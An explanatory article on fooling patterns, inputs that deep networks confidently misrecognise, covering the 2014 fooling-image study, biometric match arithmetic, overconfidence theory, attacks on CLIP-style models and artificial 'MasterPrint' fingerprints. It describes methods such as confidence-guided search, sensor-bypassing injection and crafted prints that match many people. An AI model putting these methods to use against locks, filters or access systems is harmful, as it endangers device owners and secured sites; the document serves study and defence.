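# Fooling patterns and deployed recognition systems: the security risk to face, fingerprint and voice recognition, image search and driverless cars

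## What is a fooling pattern, and what was the warning about deployed systems?

A fooling pattern is an input that a deep neural network confidently recognises as a particular thing, although people see or hear no such thing in it. A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple computing units that learns from examples to sort images, sounds or other data into categories, or to compare them. Phones use such networks to recognise their owners, search engines to identify what a picture shows, and driverless cars to find road signs and pedestrians. A pattern that fools the network might therefore unlock a phone or stop a car.

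Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term "fooling images". They generated pictures that look to people like television static or abstract wallpaper, but that a well-known image classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence. Other researchers had already found a related weakness: an invisible change to a photograph can make a network label a lion as a library. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, starts from a genuine photograph in which people still see the lion, whereas a fooling pattern doesn't require a photograph of a real object.

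The security warning takes up one paragraph near the end of the discussion. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could exploit false positives (reports of a person, object or topic that is not there) wherever people use deep networks to recognise images or other kinds of data. For example, an attacker might target a security camera that relies on face or voice recognition, or present white noise in place of a face, fingerprints or a voice. The mention of fingerprints extends the concern to biometric logins on phones and laptops, though the paragraph does not name them. A background pattern that visitors to a web page overlook might also lead a search engine to treat the page as being about a different topic. The paragraph mentions driverless cars only briefly, as an example of the safety-critical industries that were adopting deep networks.

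They thought the biometric case was worse because people nearby might not realise that an attack was under way. A guard who sees a visitor hold an employee's photograph up to the camera would recognise the attack at once, but might not if the visitor held up a sheet of grey static.

All of this was conjecture, as the phrase "one can imagine" indicates. Nguyen and colleagues had tested only image classifiers, networks trained to name the object in a photograph or read a handwritten digit. They gave the networks the patterns as image files rather than through a camera, and they tested no system enrolled with a person's face, fingerprint or voice. These classifiers also had to assign every input to one of their categories, while a system that controls entry to a building can reject an input. It was reasonable to suspect that deployed systems would share the weakness, since they were beginning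 to use the same family of networks, but nobody had yet shown it.

The warning reached a wider public a few months later, shortly before the team was due to present the work at a conference in Boston in June 2015. Steele (2015) wrote the announcement, *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, for Cornell University, where Yosinski was a graduate student. In it Yosinski made two of the cases more concrete. A facial recognition system might accept an apparently abstract image as an authorised visitor, and malicious web pages might carry fake images to fool image search engines or get past "safe search" filters. The filter case differs a little from the rest because the attacker mostly wants the network to miss something. Fred Schneider, a computer security specialist at Cornell, added targets that the original paragraph lacks, including systems that choose advertisements and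 systems that help an intelligence agency decide whether an activity is suspicious.

### Three kinds of false positive

The warning is about false positives in general. The attacks that researchers have since built on the same idea fall into groups that behave quite differently, so we can infer little about one group from evidence about another.

Nguyen and colleagues made meaningless patterns of static, stripes or repeated blobs. Nobody sees a face or a road sign in them. The equivalent in sound would be a hiss or garble that nobody would hear as a speaker.

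An artificial sample, by contrast, looks or sounds genuine, and people who see one correctly recognize it as a fingerprint or a face. But it belongs to nobody, and the system errs by matching it to a real person, or to many at once. It counts as a fooling pattern only in the sense that no human would recognize those people in it.

An altered object is a real person or thing that someone has changed so that a network misidentifies it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), cites two early examples in its classification of attacks on machine learning: printed eyeglass frames that can make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and black and white stickers that defeat a road-sign classifier. Onlookers still see a person in glasses or a sign with stickers on it. The frames can also keep the wearer from being recognised at all, which researchers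 call dodging. They call being recognised as someone else impersonation, and only impersonation produces a false positive.

Holding up a photograph of the victim or playing a recording of the victim's voice is different from all of these. In such a replay, the network correctly identifies the victim, as any bystander would, but the check that a live person is in front of the sensor fails. A cloned voice or a fabricated video of the victim belongs with the photograph for the same reason.

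The attacks also require different things from the attacker. A replay requires material from the victim, which is often easy to get. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for login systems at US federal agencies, do not count biometric characteristics as secrets, because anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on the things they touch. An artificial sample that matches many people requires no material from any of them. To aim a meaningless pattern at one particular person, the attacker normally needs a picture of that person or the system's stored record of them. Unlike a replay, both the artificial sample and the meaningless pattern require some knowledge of how the recognition network responds.

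### From sensor to decision

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it first takes a picture with its camera. A fingerprint lock uses a small reader instead, and a voice system uses a microphone. Detection software then searches the picture for a face and cuts it out. If it finds none, or only a blurred one, the process can end there. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for biometric terms, calls this outcome "failure to acquire". The 2014 experiments had no such check. On the phone, a square of static has to pass as a face, or at least as something worth comparing, before the system compares it with anything.

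Next, a network turns the sample into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training makes the network produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. According to Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology*, a device with the company's fingerprint lock keeps only this list, which Apple calls a "mathematical representation", and not an image of the finger. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes the same kind of matching for faces. The template is the stored embedding made when the owner enrolled.

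The system then compares the new embedding with the template and computes a score. Write *f* for the network, *x* for the new sample, *t* for the template, *s* for the measure of similarity and *τ* for the threshold. The system declares a match when

*s*(*f*(*x*), *t*) ≥ *τ*.

The rule accepts any input *x* whose embedding is close enough to *t*, whether or not *x* looks like a face to anybody. A fooling pattern would exploit this. ISO/IEC states that a confirmed claim of identity indicates that a threshold has been met but does not establish that the claim is true.

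Two safeguards protect the comparison, a limit on failed attempts and a liveness check. The liveness check, also called presentation attack detection (PAD), looks for signs that the sensor faces a live person and not a photograph, mask or recording. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* says the device demands the passcode after five failed matches. NIST allows federal systems five consecutive failures, or ten if they have an adequate liveness check, then requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt and an overall cap of 50 or 100. It requires liveness checks for faces and recommends them for fingerprints and irises.

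An attacker can also try to bypass the sensor. In an injection attack, false data enters the system after the sensor, for instance through a compromised device or software that imitates a camera. This suits a meaningless pattern because the image arrives exactly as the attacker computed it, without distortion from a lens, glare or an odd angle. NIST therefore recommends that the receiving system check whether the data came from a sensor it can trust.

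Image search engines and driverless cars share the middle of this chain but lack much of the rest. A search engine receives pictures as files, so a pattern doesn't have to pass through a sensor, and it ranks them by how well they fit a query instead of admitting or refusing anyone. A car has cameras, but it doesn't look for an enrolled owner or count attempts. Its software searches frame after frame for signs, vehicles and people. NIST describes object detectors of this sort as harder to attack than plain classifiers because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many candidate boxes of different sizes. The physical pattern must also keep working as distance, angle and lighting change.

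### False matches and the arithmetic of attempts

Biometric systems perform either verification or identification. In verification, the system compares a sample with that of the one person the user claims to be, as a phone does when someone unlocks it. In identification, it compares the sample with those of everyone enrolled, as a camera system does when it checks a face against a watch list or a list of employees allowed through a door.

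The basic measure of error for both is the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that the system wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but turns away more genuine users. NIST notes that designers usually favour a low FMR, because a genuine user who fails can try again.

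"False acceptance" is the more familiar term, but its meaning depends on whether the person claims to match a given sample or claims not to, as the trade news site Biometric Update points out. ISO/IEC use the false accept rate only for whole transactions and the false match rate (FMR) only for comparisons. The difference matters here because one transaction may contain several comparisons.

Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's device at less than 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, the fingerprint lock, with one enrolled finger, and at less than 1 in 1 million for Face ID. Suppose the rate applies to each attempt. One attempt by a stranger fails with probability 1 − FMR. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − FMR)^*k*, so the chance of at least one false match is

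1 − (1 − FMR)^*k*.

With a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one false match in five attempts is 1 − 0.99998⁵, or about 1 in 10,000. For small rates, the chance over *k* attempts is very nearly *k* × FMR, so five attempts make a false match about five times as likely as one.

Enrolling more templates has the same effect as allowing more attempts. Apple gives a false match rate of up to 1 in 10,000 for Touch ID with five enrolled fingers, which is five times the single-finger rate. The worked example above gives the same figure for five tries against one stored finger. Someone who has five tries against five stored fingers gets 25 comparisons. A search among *N* enrolled people multiplies the exposure in the same way, with *N* in place of *k*. ISO/IEC accordingly note that the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not enrolled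 that still return somebody, depends on the size of the database.

| Case | FMR per comparison | Comparisons | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch ID, one finger enrolled, five attempts | 1 in 50,000 | 5 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Touch ID, five fingers enrolled, five attempts | 1 in 50,000 | 25 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Face ID, one appearance enrolled, five attempts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | about 1 in 200,000 |
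| NIST's minimum accuracy, five attempts | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| NIST's minimum accuracy, overall cap of 50 attempts | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | about 1 in 200 |
| One search among 10,000 people (assumed rate) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| One search among 1,000,000 people (assumed rate) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 63 in 100 |

A false-match rate that is excellent for a phone is therefore far too high for a search through a million faces, which needs a much stricter threshold. An intruder also has an easier task when the system compares them with many people, because a door that opens for any employee will open no matter which employee the system mistakes the intruder for.

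Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification, because five presses of the same stranger's finger resemble one another. If the first scores far below the threshold, the next four probably will too. But the chance of at least one false match in *k* attempts cannot exceed *k* × FMR, as long as each attempt on its own has the stated false match rate (FMR). That condition holds for random strangers but not for some groups. Apple warns that false matches on Face ID are more likely between twins, between siblings who look alike, and among children under 13.

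It fails altogether for an attacker who chooses what to present. NIST's requirement of 1 in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger and hope it matches. The guidelines allow biometrics only alongside a physical device, partly because the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks". ISO/IEC make a similar point about the test comparisons behind the rate, which the field used to call "impostor trials" although they do not accurately model real impostors. Suppose an attacker had an artificial fingerprint that matched 1 percent of enrolled fingers. The system's official rate of 1 in 50,000 would still be correct, but it would not measure the risk from this attacker. With five independent samples of that quality, the formula gives about a 4.9 percent chance of a match on a randomly chosen phone, roughly 490 times the chance for a stranger using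 their own fingers.

### How much the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can make such a sample depends largely on what they can learn about the network. NIST defines white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. It concedes that this is a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the network's outputs. Many real situations fall in between. For example, an attacker may know which network design a product uses but not the numerical values the network acquired in training.

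Some black-box systems return a confidence score, so an attacker can keep altering the input and check whether each change raises the score. Others return only a decision. Nguyen and colleagues used one white-box method and one black-box method. The white-box method used the network's internals to compute which change to the picture would raise its confidence. The black-box method, an evolutionary search, needed only the confidence scores but took thousands of rounds of variation and selection.

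A locked phone gives an attacker much less information. It only shows whether it opened, and it asks for the passcode after five failures, so a search of thousands of rounds is impossible. The attacker has to develop the pattern on their own network and hope that it also fools the target, which researchers call transfer. In the 2014 experiments, roughly a fifth of the patterns made for one network received the same label from a second network of a different design. Both networks had learned from the same photographs, an advantage that someone attacking a commercial face or fingerprint system may not have.

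## Why do networks give near-certain answers to meaningless patterns?

Nguyen and colleagues found their patterns through a search guided by the network's confidence. They worked mainly with two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet is a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images 28 pixels square. AlexNet is much larger and learned from 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet collection to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, such as starfish and remote controls. It picked the wrong class for about 43 percent of new photographs, which was respectable at the time.

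### Evolution and gradient ascent

The evolutionary search keeps one champion image for each class. In each round it copies a champion, alters the copy at random and runs the network on the result. If the altered copy scores higher for any class than that class's champion, the copy replaces that champion.

The results depend on how the search represents an image. With direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers and mutates independently, so the images look like static. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is instead a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position. One mutation can change the whole picture, and the program easily produces stripes, symmetry and repetition. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that this encoding would produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used it to breed some by picking the images they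 liked. AlexNet often gave those pictures labels related to the ones the visitors had chosen.

On the digits, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99 percent within 200 generations with either encoding. The images looked nothing like digits, though they contained fragments of them. The patterned images that LeNet classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

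AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59 percent, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99 percent or more. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's median of 86.7 percent on real photographs that it labelled correctly. Its median on the full set of 50,000 photographs was 60.3 percent.

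The white-box method, gradient ascent, repeatedly changes all the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. It too produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence.

Once someone knows the label, many of the patterned images make some sense. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding to it. The network seems to have counted the parts without taking their arrangement into account, whereas a person would see that a photograph of an animal with a dozen pairs of ears was wrong.

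### Other networks and retraining

If the patterns depend on features that any network would learn, they should also fool a second network, and to some extent they do. A second network with the same design and training photographs as the first, differing only in its random starting values, gave 64.4 percent of the ImageNet patterns the same label. But both networks were at least 99 percent confident for only 6.1 percent of them. Between different designs, 20.7 percent of patterns carried over from GoogLeNet to AlexNet and 17.3 percent in the other direction. So the patterns depend partly on features that networks share and partly on the quirks of one network.

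Requiring several networks to agree does not remove the weakness if the attacker can search against all of them together. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks and evolved patterns to raise that average. The average still reached 90 percent or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes, with a median of 65.2 percent.

An obvious remedy is to train the network on the images that fooled it. The team added a class for fooling images, trained a new network with the old patterns in that class, and ran the search again. On MNIST they repeated this until they had 15 networks, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in the new patterns dipped to 72.5 percent for one of these networks but was back up to 99.15 percent for the last. On ImageNet, retraining once cut the median from 88.1 to 11.7 percent.

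The retrained ImageNet network had learned to spot the style of the pattern-producing program, whether or not the picture showed anything. Given 70 of the recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. That helps against an attacker who keeps using the program, but there is no reason to expect it to help against one who switches to another method. *AdvFoolGen* (2020) reports a similar limit for fooling images that come from a neural generator. A network that had learned to reject images from one stage of the generator's training was still easy to fool with images from a different stage.

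### More room than the examples fill

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the cause is that these networks are discriminative models, which learn the probability of each label given the picture, *p*(*y* | *x*). Training leads such a model to draw boundaries between classes, but doesn't require it to mark where the examples of a class end and everything else begins.

Most possible images don't resemble any digit. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^1,888 different forms. MNIST supplies 60,000 of them for training, and LeNet has to assign each of the rest to one of ten digits. The region assigned to each digit is therefore vastly larger than the part its examples occupy, and an image can lie far from the region's boundaries without resembling a digit.

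A network's confidence comes from a formula called the softmax. For each class *k* the network computes a raw score *z*ₖ, and its confidence in that class is

*e*^*z*ₖ / (*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … + *e*^*z*ₙ).

The confidences always add up to 1, so the network has no way to answer "none of these". The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so a class that fits badly still gets nearly all the confidence if it scores far enough above the others.

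Small changes can add up to a wide margin between classes because an image contains so many numbers. AlexNet takes in about 150,000, for 227 by 227 pixels in three colours. Suppose that a slight change to each number, in the right direction, raises the score for "starfish" by 0.0001 relative to each of the 999 other classes. All the changes together raise it by about 15. If the classes started level, the confidence in "starfish" is then 1 / (1 + 999 × *e*^(−15)), or 99.97 percent. Real networks do not behave this simply, but Nguyen and colleagues cite related work in which Ian Goodfellow and others attribute the problem to the same combination of scores that respond almost linearly to small changes and inputs with very many dimensions.

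### Certainty far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a formal version of part of this account. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers consist of these units and steps that only add, multiply by constants, average or take a maximum.

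Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region it is an affine function, meaning that every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Multiplying any input *x* by a growing factor *α* moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate as *α* grows. Unless two classes have the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence for the highest-scoring class approaches 1.

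An example with two classes shows this. Suppose that along some line class A scores 0.8*α* + 0.1 and class B scores 0.3*α* + 0.4. A's lead over B is then 0.5*α* − 0.3, and the confidence in A is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−lead)).

| Factor *α* | Score for A | Score for B | Lead of A | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 90% |
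| 10 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 99.1% |
| 20 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 99.99% |

The input in the bottom row is the same picture as in the top row, only twenty times brighter, so it gives the network no new information about what the picture shows. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, but here that only means *α* has to be larger to produce a near-certain answer.

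Real pictures, however, have a maximum brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the brightest pixel in *x* is at 0.5, the largest permitted factor is 2, and the confidence in the example stops at 67 percent. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images for this reason. To test how much the limit helps in practice, they started from random noise and looked for the smallest factor that gave 99.9 percent confidence. The median was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for one that recognises small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 collection), so most of the resulting inputs were too bright to be valid images. Yet when they cut every value back to the permitted range, the digit classifier was still more than 95 percent confident about 98.7 percent of the noise images, and the CIFAR-10 classifier about 99.9 percent of them.

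Not every classifier behaves like this. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, an older design whose scores depend on the distance to stored examples, divides its confidence almost evenly among the classes when an input is far from all of them. Including random noise in the training of their CIFAR-10 ReLU network lowered its average confidence on such noise from 82.5 to 10 percent, which for ten classes is pure guessing. But a search among slight alterations of the noise raised it to 98.5 percent. Confidence stayed low under the search, at 11.2 percent, only when they also ran the search during training and corrected the network on the worst noise it found. This is a better result than the retraining on MNIST, though the test covered only slight alterations of noise like that used in training.

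The theorem also does not cover the many newer networks that contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that after such a step the scores remain bounded however far the input moves, so the runaway growth in the table cannot happen. If that growth were the main reason fooling patterns work, networks with layer normalisation ought to resist them.

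### Would a model of the pictures themselves notice?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that generative models would help, because these models learn how probable the picture itself is, *p*(*x*), as well as its label. A fooling pattern should be a very improbable picture, so the system could disregard its label. In 2014 generative models could not yet handle images as large as ImageNet's, so the idea could not yet be tested at that scale.

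Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption behind it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a generative model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured the results in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean that the model assigns a picture a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers only 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, which means the model rated a typical house number roughly 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical picture of the kind it was trained on. The same error occurred with two other types of generative model, and with Glow when it was trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles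 as more likely than house numbers.

A biased coin helps explain how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but it will almost certainly never occur. Real sequences contain about 600 heads, because far more of the possible sequences have about that many. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute the failure to a similar mismatch between what is most likely and what is typical. They propose checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data instead of whether it is high. Their test detected the foreign pictures in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

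These comparisons are between collections of real pictures, and the results might differ for fooling patterns. There is still some reason for concern, because *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the misplaced preference is strongest for data "simpler" than the training set, and stripes and repeated blobs are simpler than photographs. The generative approach has done better on handwritten digits. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes a classifier with a generative structure, inspired partly by the fooling images. It resisted small changes to genuine digits better than the best earlier defence, and many of the altered digits that did fool it looked meaningful to people too. But digits are the easiest case, and the general expectation that a generative model would recognise a fooling pattern as improbable has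 not held up.

### Newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, so the weakness might have disappeared as networks improved. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50, from the mid-2010s, is a much deeper network of the same general family as AlexNet. ViT-B/16, from 2020, is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another, much as language models relate words. It also uses layer normalisation.

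The paper also introduces a simpler search called SPOOF, after which it is named. SPOOF starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time and keeps the change only if confidence in the chosen class goes up. The table shows the median confidence in the chosen class, in percent.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, original effort | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
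| Patterned images, longer search | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| Static, original effort | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Static, longer search | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| SPOOF | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

With the original number of trials, the AlexNet figures are close to those from 2014, so the old result replicates. But static scored low only because there were too few trials. With about six times as many per class, static fooled AlexNet almost completely.

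SPOOF altered only 1.25 percent of the pixels for ResNet-50 and 3.62 percent for ViT-B/16. The images are black squares with scattered coloured dots. The mean confidence for ResNet-50 was 79.53 percent, so the search fell far short of certainty for a minority of classes, which the medians don't show. For ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41 percent.

The newest of the three networks was the easiest to fool with static or dots, even though the theorem does not apply to it because its scores cannot grow without limit. ResNet-50, to which the theorem does apply, was the hardest to fool with the longer searches. The theorem proves that a class of networks can give near-certain answers to inputs unlike their training data, but it does not explain which networks are easiest to fool in practice. The broader idea, that training does not constrain a network's answers to most possible images, fits all three.

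Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with a class for fooling images. On ResNet-50, this cut the longer search with static from 79.51 percent to 2.60 percent. Retraining made almost no difference to static on the other two networks, and SPOOF reached at least 97 percent on all three when it had three times as many trials. The retrained networks had seen examples of the attacks in advance, which made their task easier than the one a full defence would face. However, they were also at a disadvantage because the researchers adjusted only the final layer of each, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. More thorough retraining might do better.

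SPOOF has clear limits as a threat to deployed systems. It needs the confidence score after every trial, and even against ViT-B/16 it took 13,700 trials to reach a median confidence of 95 percent. The researchers also supplied the images as files, whereas a camera would probably blur scattered single pixels into their surroundings.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses a failure in models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Other researchers had named it the "mirage". The models give confident, and often correct, answers to questions about an image when there is no image at all. They must be drawing on the wording of the question and what usually goes with it. This resembles the fooling pattern because the models' confidence again doesn't reflect what is in the picture, but here no one has optimised the input. The mirage doesn't show how easily a particular pattern could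 steer such a model to a particular answer.

There is direct evidence for CLIP, a model many such systems have built on. CLIP turns pictures and captions into embeddings and scores how well they match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, compared famous paintings with their titles. A painting and its own title scored about 0.3, and an image of random noise scored between 0.13 and 0.18 with every title. A single optimised image, meaningless to people, scored about 0.55 with all ten titles, higher than the paintings themselves. Two later models of the same type, BLIP and SigLIP, had the same weakness. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports fooling images that raise CLIP's similarity score by 27.3 percent on average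 while keeping their visual quality.

### Why a biometric matcher is a different target

CLIP resembles a face or fingerprint matcher more than it resembles AlexNet, because it compares embeddings and doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of classes. A matcher that uses cosine similarity computes

*s*(*f*(*x*), *t*) = *f*(*x*) · *t* / (|*f*(*x*)| |*t*|),

where the vertical bars stand for length. If an input makes the embedding *f*(*x*) ten times longer, the top and the bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and the score stays the same. An attacker therefore gains nothing from the growth that drives a ReLU classifier to certainty. The embedding has to point in the right direction.

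That requirement is hard to meet in a space of many dimensions. Consider an idealised matcher whose embeddings have 512 numbers and spread evenly in all directions. If the first axis points along the victim's template, the cosine similarity between the template and a random embedding of length 1 is the embedding's first coordinate. The squares of all 512 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/512, and the typical size (standard deviation) of a coordinate is 1/√512, or about 0.044. With a threshold of 0.3, a random embedding matches only if its first coordinate is almost seven standard deviations above the average, which happens a few times in a trillion.

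This explains why a sheet of arbitrary static should not open a phone. It gives much less assurance against an attacker who has the victim's template or photograph and can run the same network, because that attacker can search for an input whose embedding points towards the template. The right direction is rare, but that matters little when the attacker can measure at every step whether the input is getting closer. The result for CLIP shows that comparing directions does not by itself prevent such a search from succeeding.

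CLIP may be unusually vulnerable, though. Its pictures and captions occupy separate regions of the space, so even a perfect pair scores only about 0.3, which leaves plenty of room for a fooling image to score higher. When Freiberger and colleagues moved the two regions closer together, an image that had outscored 99.92 percent of genuine photographs outscored only 3.2 percent. A new image optimised against the altered model still outscored 63.2 percent. A face matcher compares faces with faces, so it has no such gap. But an impostor can still be accepted by scoring above the threshold, even if the genuine user would score higher.

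An attacker who knows nothing about the victim has no specific direction to aim for and must find one that suits many people. The idealised space has no such direction, but real embeddings are less evenly spread. The noise image scored 0.13 to 0.18 with every title, which would be three to four standard deviations above the mean if CLIP's embeddings pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions.

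Even slight crowding among templates can let one input match everyone. Suppose every template in a matcher has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to one common direction. Two strangers' templates then have an average similarity of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. With the threshold at 0.3, the chance that two strangers match is still only about 1 in 10 million, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. But an input whose embedding points exactly in the common direction scores 0.3 with every template and matches everyone. Designers can remove this shared component by subtracting the average embedding. Smaller clusters of people whose fingerprints or faces have similar embeddings are harder to remove, and an attacker who knows nothing about the victim has to rely on them.

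## Can an artificial fingerprint match many people?

A phone's fingerprint reader is often smaller than a fingertip, so each touch gives it only part of the print. Most matching software compares prints by their minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, using each point's position and the direction of the ridge there. A partial print contains fewer minutiae, so the partial prints of two strangers are more likely to agree by chance. The software also has to tolerate small differences, because pressure, moisture and the angle of the finger shift the minutiae from one touch to the next.

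People don't put a finger down in exactly the same place every time, so a phone with a small reader stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if a new touch matches any of them. This makes the phone less likely to reject its owner, but each extra print also gives a stranger another chance to unlock it.

### How stored prints multiply the risk

With *m* stored partial prints and a false match rate of *p* per comparison, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives the chance that one touch matches at least one stored print:

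1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If a single comparison has a 0.1 percent chance of a false match (*p*), 12 stored prints raise the chance to 1.2 percent. If the owner enrols two fingers and the stranger has five attempts, there are 2 × 12 × 5 = 120 comparisons and the chance rises to 11.3 percent.

*MasterPrint* (2017), by Roy, Memon and Ross, investigated how much an attacker could gain by choosing the print. In one result, quoted in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), a single print matched 1.4 percent of the stored partial prints at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent. It matched 10.6 percent of the people, because each person had 12 partial prints stored. If the matches had been independent, it would have matched 15.6 percent of the people. The real figure is lower because the matches were concentrated in fewer people, who each matched on about 1.6 of their 12 prints on average.

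### MasterPrints

A MasterPrint is a partial print that matches at least 4 percent of the other people in a collection. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey, 2019) reports that the 2017 study found 1,203 MasterPrints in a collection of 8,220 partial prints, or about 15 percent.

Roy, Memon and Ross obtained MasterPrints in two ways. First, they compared every real print in a collection with all the others and picked those that matched most often. Then they used these prints as starting points for artificial ones, changing the minutiae step by step and keeping the changes that increased the number of matches. The second method produces a template, a list of minutiae that matching software can read but nobody could press against a sensor. The five best MasterPrints together matched 26.46 percent of the people in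 a collection from a capacitive sensor, the electrical kind that phones used at the time, and 65.2 percent in a collection from an optical scanner.

Roy, Memon and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, improved the search by varying a population of templates at once. They developed the templates on half the fingers in each collection and tested them on the other half, using VeriFinger, a commercial fingerprint matcher. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent, five templates tried in turn matched 47 percent of people in the capacitive collection and 84 percent in the optical one.

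Much of the gap between the two collections probably comes from the number of stored prints. The capacitive collection has 12 partial prints per finger, while the optical one has about 82 because the researchers made it by cutting full prints into overlapping pieces. Even an ordinary stranger making five attempts at this FMR could match up to a third of the people in the optical collection, compared with about 6 percent in the capacitive one. The capacitive results are therefore the better guide to phones.

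In *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) varied the number of stored pieces per finger, starting with an average of 415 overlapping pieces from the optical collection. Five MasterPrints matched 32 percent of fingers when the system kept all the pieces, but 12 percent when it kept only a handful chosen at random. Choosing the pieces for their coverage of the finger and their resistance to known MasterPrints cut this to 6 percent. But the system recognised the owner best when it kept all the pieces. Joshi and colleagues found a sharper version of this trade-off with a matcher that required minutiae to agree exactly. It eliminated MasterPrints from their test collection but rejected about 35 percent of genuine prints.

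### DeepMasterPrints

An attacker needs a fingerprint image to fool a sensor. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced one by combining a neural generator with an evolutionary search. They trained the generator on real fingerprints, alongside a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. The trained generator turns any list of 100 numbers into an image with the ridges and texture of a fingerprint. The search varies the numbers, runs each resulting image through the matcher and favours the lists whose images match the most people.

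As in the fooling-image experiments of 2014, the search needs only the matcher's output, not knowledge of how the matcher works. The 2014 search could produce any picture that scored well, but this one is limited to pictures that the generator can produce. Bontrager and colleagues restricted the search to fingerprint images partly to help the results carry over to other people and other matchers.

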